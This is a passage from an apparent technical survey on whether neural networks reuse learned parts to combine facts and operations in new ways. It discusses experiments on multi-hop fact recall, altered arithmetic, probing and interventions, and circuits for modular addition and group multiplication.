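There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, fine-tuning included the two separate facts and the combined question, answered both directly and step by step. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. But their direct answers to the 243 new questions were no better than chance.

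Every question combined the same two relations, spouse and birthplace. The models had 450 examples of that pair and still failed on new people when answering directly. In the terms used for the arithmetic grid, their direct answers look like a memorised solution, while their written answers apply a general method. Without the written answers, one might have concluded that the models had not learned the facts properly.

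The researchers first suspected the same problem as in Wang and colleagues' two-step questions, that the second fact was not available in a later layer than the first. If this were the only problem, about half of the chains should be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50 per cent. To test this further, they trained the first facts into the early layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into later ones, but accuracy on the combined questions did not improve. The order of storage therefore does not seem to be the whole explanation, although this kind of training also made the model worse at recalling single facts, which weakens the test.

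An additional loss term rewarded the model for representing Hay in a middle layer when it read "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. The term did not reward the model for using that representation in the next step.

Three other arrangements did produce correct direct answers.

| Where the two facts came from | Direct answers to new combined questions |
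|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance |
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents, with storage order controlled | Chance |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
| The prompt, mixed with ten other chains | Above chance |
| One from fine-tuning, one from pretraining | About 20% correct |

The model may not combine the two facts even when they appear in one document. Balesni and colleagues point out that "Showing" then regularly appears after "Russ", so the model can learn a direct link between them and answer correctly without using Hay or any reusable parts. Facts in the prompt are also easier to combine, because attention can read both without retrieving either from the weights.

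The last row of the table is the best evidence of composition. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts that linked invented people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, or when it was released, without naming it. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled the new facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the relevant facts about the real things about 65 per cent of the time. It correctly answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions, or roughly 30 per cent of those for which it probably knew both facts.

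The pretraining data can't have contained these answers, since Nadia does not exist. The model must have used its existing knowledge of Scala in a new combination. But it may have learned to treat Nadia's name partly as another label for Scala, as it may have treated City 50337 as a label for Paris. Correct answers alone don't show whether it first retrieved Scala and then looked up the creator. The food questions about hidden cities also required the model to combine one new link with existing knowledge, and it succeeded for much the same reason. Two new functions or two new facts were much harder to combine.

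Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty arises because the linking entity is an output in one fact and an input in the other. From the fact about Russ, the model learns a representation of Hay that makes it produce her name. From the fact about her birthplace, it learns to retrieve "Showing" from her name as it appears in text. The two representations may not match. Writing "Hay" in a chain of thought solves the problem because it turns the output back into an input.

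*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) supports this suggestion with results from small models. A standard transformer answered almost no questions whose linking entity had never appeared in a combined training question. Two designs that pass this entity on as an input token answered nearly all of them, at least when training covered only the answers.

The mismatch would not explain why a fact from pretraining works better as the second step. Perhaps Scala appears in so many contexts in the pretraining data that the model can look up its creator from several kinds of representation, whereas Hay appeared in only two fine-tuning facts. Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also acknowledge that training on more combined questions per fact might have helped, as it did for Wang and colleagues' small transformers.

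Newer models still have trouble combining facts from memory. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with their written reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts under invented names, the models correctly answered at least 94 per cent of questions that required up to three steps. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered only 37 to 64 per cent of two-step questions and at most 12 per cent of those with four or more steps, although they could recall each fact separately.

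These percentages are not directly comparable with Balesni and colleagues' results, because the remembered facts came from pretraining. A model may have seen two of these facts in the same document, or seen the answer to the combined question, so even the 37 to 64 per cent may overstate how often it combined the facts. The failures are more informative because they occurred despite these possible advantages. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies of models' internals, which found that models often retrieve the linking entity but do not use it in later layers.

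Models do not automatically combine facts from the prompt either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens. In one test, the prompt gave three people's birth years and linked other people to them by saying who was born in the same year. No model reliably exceeded the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three years. The largest transformers reached about 50 per cent, but most of this gain over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. The much better results in *ImplicitHop* therefore probably depend on more extensive training.

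### An arithmetic rule left out of fine-tuning

The experiments so far gave a model new content and asked it to use a familiar skill. Fine-tuning might also teach the skill itself, for instance by giving the model practice at working out unfamiliar rules. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MATHEMAGIC* with nine changes to ordinary arithmetic, such as swapping two digits, adding a constant to every result or reversing the sign of every answer. Each prompt contained eight solved examples of one change, and the model had to infer the rule and apply it to a new problem.

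They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on eight of the nine changes and tested it on the ninth. Accuracy was 31.3 percentage points higher than the original model's when the held-out change was reversing the sign, only 0.4 points higher for modular arithmetic, and 25.5 points lower for swapping digits. Fine-tuning on a single change reduced accuracy on all the others.

The missing rule in this test is a new component, not a new combination of trained ones. In Abedsoltan and colleagues' theorem, too, a learner cannot select an operation missing from its list. Only a general method for inferring rules from examples could have carried over, and the model apparently did not learn one.

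It is unclear how much of this failure came from leaving out a rule, because the model also did poorly on new problems for rules it had trained on. When fine-tuning covered all nine rules, accuracy on new problems still fell by 21.4 points for swapping digits and by 14.3 points for rotating them. All the training examples came from one random seed, which also sets details such as which digits change places. The model may have memorised these details instead of learning to infer them from the prompt. Reversing the sign has no such details to memorise, and it was the only rule on which the model clearly improved in both tests.

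Models often fall back on the ordinary arithmetic they learned in pretraining, which gives the wrong answer to about 80 per cent of the problems in this experiment. Fine-tuning on eight altered forms of arithmetic could make a model less likely to use ordinary arithmetic, and that alone may help with a simple alteration such as a change of sign. The 31.3-point gain is therefore weak evidence of a shared method for inferring rules.

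Larger models can infer many of these rules without fine-tuning. With 512 examples in the prompt, GPT-5 solved 87.2 per cent of the problems across all nine changes, compared with 38.7 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned only the smaller model, so their experiment does not show whether a stronger one would learn a method that transfers.

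## Looking inside the network: shared parts and rival implementations

Some rival implementations give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. The arithmetic grid has a simple example. The change for the empty cell −8 then −2 follows from the totals in three trained cells:

(−8 then +5) + (+5 then −2) − (+5 then +5) = (−3) + 3 − 10 = −10.

The first total contains the effect of −8 in first position, and the second contains the effect of −2 in second position. Subtracting the third removes the two effects of +5. This works because the table has the additive form that Lippl and Stachenfeld studied. A network could learn one offset for each operation in each position and add two of them to the starting number.

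Given 50, −8, −2, a network that applies the operations in turn computes 42 and then 40. An additive network reaches 40 without computing 42. Its offsets don't have to be −8 and −2, because adding 100 to every first-position offset and subtracting 100 from every second-position offset would leave all the totals the same.

These networks agree on all sixteen pairs and every starting number, so more test inputs wouldn't tell them apart. Both also reuse their parts, since neither has a separate rule for each pair. But only the first can apply an operation to the result of another, which matters when an operation's effect depends on its input. If the grid included doubling, "−2 then double" would turn 50 into 96. Adding the changes that each operation would make to the starting number (−2 and +50) would give 98 instead.

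### What probes, removal and interventions can show

Reading the value 42 from the activations of a network that has received 50 and −8 would not show that the network computes 42. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a trained weight and adds up the results, so it can calculate 42 itself if the activations contain 50 and −8 in a simple numerical form. A probe would therefore be able to read 42 from the additive network too.

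Barez and colleagues describe a check for probes that succeed for the wrong reasons. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe gets 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on random ones, researchers learn little about the network from its success. This check would not catch the mistake about 42, because that probe uses real information. Complex probes are even riskier, because a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm of interest, according to a finding that Barez and colleagues cite.

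Removal tests whether a network needs the information. If **h** is a list of activations and **w** is the direction that a probe has found, researchers replace **h** with

**h** − (**h** · **w** / ‖**w**‖²) **w**,

which deletes the part of **h** that lies along **w** and leaves the rest. A large drop in accuracy shows that the network depends on something in that direction. If accuracy doesn't change, the network may still use the information, because it may have a second copy elsewhere. Removal can also delete more than intended. In the additive network, the direction for 42 combines the directions for 50 and −8, so deleting it would damage the answer even though the network never computed 42.

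Swapping activations between two inputs gives a more specific test. For example, researchers could run the network on 50, −8, −2 but replace the activations after the first operation with those from a run on 30, +5. The network's answer would then depend on which implementation it uses.

| What the copied activations contribute | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| The intermediate value, 35 | 33 |
| Only the change made by the first operation, +5 | 53 |
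| Nothing that the network uses | 40 |

An output of 33 would be good evidence that the network applies the second operation to the result of the first. An output of 40 would be harder to interpret, since the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or position. Barez and colleagues recommend further checks, such as changing random components of the same size to compare the effect, and testing whether the identified parts can produce the behaviour on their own.

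Researchers also need to test a part in more than one task to show that it is shared. Lindsey and colleagues did this by moving features from English prompts into French and Chinese ones.

### Readable concepts that do not recombine

A network may contain all the information it needs and still be unable to use that information in a new combination. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied this with image networks that had to name two properties of an image, such as its colour and shape, after training that left out some combinations. This test has the same structure as an unspecified pair, although naming two properties differs from applying two operations in order.

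When each property had three values and training covered six of the nine combinations, the networks were nearly perfect on those six and much worse on new ones. Accuracy at recognising coloured digits, for example, fell by around 78 per cent. Adding more images of the same combinations hardly helped. When training covered only three combinations, accuracy still fell by 60 to 80 per cent with four times as many images. Training on a wider variety of combinations did help, and the networks' internal representations changed as the variety increased.

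| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of probes | Network's accuracy on new combinations | Linear organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Chance | Little |
| 25 to 75% | 100% | 60 to 80% | Partial |
| Over 75% | No further gain | Above 90% on most datasets | Strong |

In the middle row, a probe could read both properties perfectly, but the network often got new combinations wrong. This happened because the researchers trained the probes on every combination, including those withheld from the network, whereas the network's own output layer had learned only from the familiar ones. The network contained the information about a new combination, but not in a form its output layer had learned to use. Redhardt and colleagues could also decode a task's components from networks that solved new combinations, but being able to decode the components does not guarantee that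 a network can solve them in new combinations.

Linear organisation means that the representation of a combination is the sum of one vector (a list of numbers) for each value:

**u**(red square) = **u**(red) + **u**(square).

Uselis and colleagues measured how close the networks came to this with *R*², the share of variation in the activations that such sums explain. It exceeded 0.8 when training covered most combinations. The vectors for the two properties were also nearly at right angles, so changing the shape had little effect on the reading of colour. In such a network, red adds the same vector for a red square as for a red circle, so an output layer trained on red circles can also recognise red in squares.

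Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representation is perfectly linear, two combinations for each value are enough to train an output layer that gets every other combination right. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations would be enough. The counting argument that required seven cells for the arithmetic grid gives a minimum of 19 here. As in the grid, the combinations also have to be connected through shared values.

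The proof also assumes that the vectors are as independent of each other as they can be, which is impossible if there are too many values for the size of the representation. More importantly, it assumes the network already represents every combination linearly, including the new ones. It shows how little data the output layer needs once that representation exists, but not how much data the network needs to form it. The networks trained from scratch became strongly linear only when training covered more than three quarters of the combinations.

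Uselis and colleagues found that large pretrained models were partly linear. They estimated a vector for each value from two combinations, then used these vectors to classify new combinations. CLIP, trained on images with captions, did best on colours, and DINOv2, trained on images alone, did best on shapes. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on at least one property, but no model was perfect.

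The results don't establish that linear organisation causes success, because both increased as training covered more combinations. The accuracy figures are also biased upward, because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best stage of each training run.

### One addition module for direct and indirect inputs

The most direct evidence of a shared part comes from *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026), which trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59. Each number could appear directly or as a variable. Given b = 17, a = 42 and the sum b + 19, for example, the model had to look up b and answer 36.

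Training left out about 30 per cent of the 3,481 pairs of numbers in every form. If it left out 1 + 3, it also left out c + 3 when c was 1, and 1 + c when c was 3. Training also kept some variables out of one of the two positions in a sum. The model scored 99.4 per cent on the missing pairs of numbers and 99.6 per cent on variables in new positions.

These tests are less demanding than leaving out a whole task pair. Training included many sums with variables, so the model had already practised looking up a number and then adding it. It could solve sums of two variables only if training contained at least about one such sum for every five direct sums. Training may also have included some of the missing sums with the numbers swapped. This would be true of about 70 per cent of them if the experimenters chose which pairs to leave out without considering the reversed pairs.

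The evidence about sharing comes from inside the model. Attention in the first layer attaches each variable's name to its number, so that 17 carries the label b. The final position in the sequence, where the answer forms, collects the names of the variables in the sum. In the second layer, it finds the numbers with matching labels and copies them. The small network after this attention layer then has to add the two numbers. Exoo and colleagues tested whether it does the same for direct sums:

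1. They compared activations just before the small network for sequences with the same underlying sum, such as 3 + 4 written directly and with a variable in place of 3. These were much more alike than activations for different sums.
2. They took what the second attention layer copies from each of the two numbers and added the results. This gave nearly the same activations as those in the full model.
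3. They trained probes to predict the model's answer. The probes failed on activations from before the small network and succeeded on those from after it, which suggests that the addition happens there.
4. They gave the small network only the combined contributions of two numbers, without a sequence. It was right for 99.94 per cent of pairs, or all but about two of the 3,481.

The first result matters most because the small network's output depends only on the activations it receives. If direct and indirect sums produce almost the same activations, the network must process them in almost the same way. Researchers don't need to identify each neuron's role to draw this conclusion.

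The design made sharing more likely, though, because Exoo and colleagues had removed the small network from the first layer, leaving only one that could do the addition. A larger model could have separate modules for direct and indirect sums. The detailed analysis also covers only one training run, although accuracy developed similarly in a second run.

The training history also shows how a model can fail even though it has a working shared part. The model learned direct addition in roughly the first 5,000 steps and variable lookup soon afterwards. Until about step 15,000, though, it still got sums wrong when b was the second number. The addition module already worked, but the first layer paid too little attention to b in that position, so the module did not receive the right number. In the second run, a different variable caused the same kind of problem.

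### Two algorithms for modular addition

Exoo and colleagues found periodic patterns in their addition module like those Nanda and colleagues had found in theirs. These patterns alone do not determine the algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found two algorithms, both perfectly accurate.

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both place the numbers around a circle. Clock, which Nanda and colleagues described, adds the two angles. Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers and finds which line through the centre it lies on. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both give 4. Their midpoints lie towards 2 and 8, which are at opposite ends of the same line through the centre.

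Numbers directly opposite each other are a problem for the Pizza algorithm. The midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are all at the centre of the clock, although the three sums are different. The formulas for the score of a possible answer *c* show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor in the second formula depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. If the 59 numbers go round the circle once in order, this factor is 1 when *a* and *b* are equal and about 0.03 when they are 29 apart. The network compensates for these small values by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

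Zhong and colleagues used these differences to identify a network's algorithm. One measure compares how the scores respond to small changes in the representations of the first and second numbers. The response is the same for both numbers in the Pizza algorithm but generally differs in the Clock algorithm. A second measure, distance irrelevance, is low when the correct answer's score depends strongly on the distance between the numbers.

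| | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Learned | Fixed and equal |
| Similarity of responses to the two numbers | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100% | 91% |

When the researchers kept only one circle at a time in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for 75 per cent. A formula can therefore account for most of the variation in a network's scores even when the network uses a different algorithm.

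Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn Clock, though wider networks needed more attention to do so. Some networks apparently combined the two algorithms, and many used neither in a recognisable form. Among networks with perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues did not work out what most of the others were doing.

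Both known algorithms are general implementations, so the claim that the network has reusable parts doesn't depend on which one it uses. The choice only affects the explanation of how the network combines those parts. The two algorithms also affect the output scores differently, so someone who can see the scores can partly distinguish them without access to the network's activations.

### The dispute over group multiplication

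Researchers can also study the same network and disagree about its algorithm, as happened with networks that combine rearrangements of five items. There are 120 such rearrangements. The network receives two and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying the two in order. This is close to a test on task pairs, because each rearrangement is an operation and the order matters. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses this task, with a random 40 per cent of the 14,400 ordered pairs for training. The remaining 8,640 pairs are new combinations of rearrangements that appear in training.

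According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the two matrices. Mathematicians have long known how to choose the matrices so that the product represents the combined rearrangement. The network then gives each candidate answer *c* the score

tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹)),

where ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, *c*⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes *c*, and tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's main diagonal. The score is highest when *c* has the same effect as *a* and *b* together. Nanda and colleagues' algorithm for modular addition is a special case, with matrices that represent rotations.

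The evidence for this looked strong. Two of the possible sets of matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and keeping only that part of the scores reduced the test loss by 70 per cent. The input and output weights contained patterns that matched the same two sets. Removing the parts that should matter under the theory destroyed performance, while removing the others did no harm.

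*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with the same network design but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Instead, nearly all the neurons responded to whether a rearrangement belongs to a particular set, called a coset. A simple example is the set of rearrangements that move the item in one given place to another given place.

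Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement moves an item from place 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves the item from place 1 to an intermediate place, and the second has to move it from there to place 5. The neuron adds one number from each rearrangement. For the five possible intermediate places, the first rearrangement gives 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the second gives −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The sum is zero only if both rearrangements use the same intermediate place. With 25 such tests, one for each combination of starting and final place, the network can identify the answer.

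This network handles operations whose order matters by adding a separate contribution from each rearrangement, and its neurons detect whether the contributions match. It doesn't compute one result and then apply the next operation to it. So adding separate contributions can work outside arithmetic, as long as the network processes the sum further.

Stander and colleagues tested their account by changing 128 trained networks in several ways.

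| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the representations used for the first and second inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of both contributions | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of one contribution | 0% |
| Replace the neurons' usual response with the absolute value | 100% |

The last change, which takes the absolute value of each neuron's total, is the most informative. The neurons normally output zero for any negative total, which happens in about half the cases where the contributions don't match. With the absolute value, every mismatch gives a positive output. The coset account predicts that this will lower the loss, and the average loss did fall from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. Stander and colleagues say that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

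The sign changes are weaker evidence than they appear, because the matrix account predicts the same results. Reversing the signs of two matrices leaves their product unchanged, and reversing only one makes the correct answer score lowest. The earlier removal experiments had a similar weakness, because they showed that the network needed certain weights, but those weights are important under both accounts. Even the match with the matrix scores has another explanation, because Stander and colleagues prove that the number of relevant cosets shared by *c* and the correct answer is correlated with those scores.

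The coset account therefore explains more of the evidence, but the researchers reached it under unusually favourable conditions. They could test every possible input, the network had one hidden layer, and mathematicians had studied the task thoroughly. None of this is true of a large language model that translates an untrained language pair. *A Toy Model of Universality* also reports that networks trained from different random starting weights learn different sets of matrices in different orders, so even a correct explanation of one network may not describe another.

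### When several explanations pass the same tests

Better experiments may not always leave a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation. They found several kinds of ambiguity:

- More than one circuit in the same network could reproduce its behaviour.
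- One circuit could have more than one interpretation.
- More than one algorithm could match the network's behaviour under interventions.
- One algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

Different algorithms can use different intermediate steps and still always give the same answers. For example, "exactly one of A and B is true" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". If a network's activations contain enough information to work out both sets of steps, researchers may find a match for either algorithm.

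One reply is that some of these differences do not matter. If two explanations predict the same behaviour for every input and under every intervention, they may be two descriptions of one mechanism. In the additive network, for example, raising all first-position offsets by 100 and lowering all second-position offsets by 100 changes none of the answers. The shift also doesn't change the result of swapping one operation's offset for another's in the same position, because both have shifted by the same amount. The two versions are therefore equivalent for the question of whether the network reuses its parts.

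This reply works only for the interventions it covers, because versions that agree on those may still differ on others. If researchers set the first offset to zero instead of swapping it, the two versions give answers that differ by 100. The matrix and coset accounts also seemed to agree until researchers changed how the neurons respond. Differences that don't affect current answers may also affect later learning, as they did when He and colleagues' misleading model failed to combine new facts with old ones.

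Which differences matter also depends on the claim. Researchers have to rule out the additive alternative to claim that a network carries out one operation and then the other, but not to claim only that it uses the same parts for trained and untrained pairs. Suppose they find the part that represents −8 in first position in the trained pair −8 then +5, and change it so that the pair subtracts 2 instead of 3. If the untrained pair −8 then −2 uses the same part, 50, −8, −2 should now give 41 instead of 40, and pairs that don't begin with −8 should not change. The additive and step-by-step accounts both predict this result, but a network with a separate rule for each pair should still give 40.
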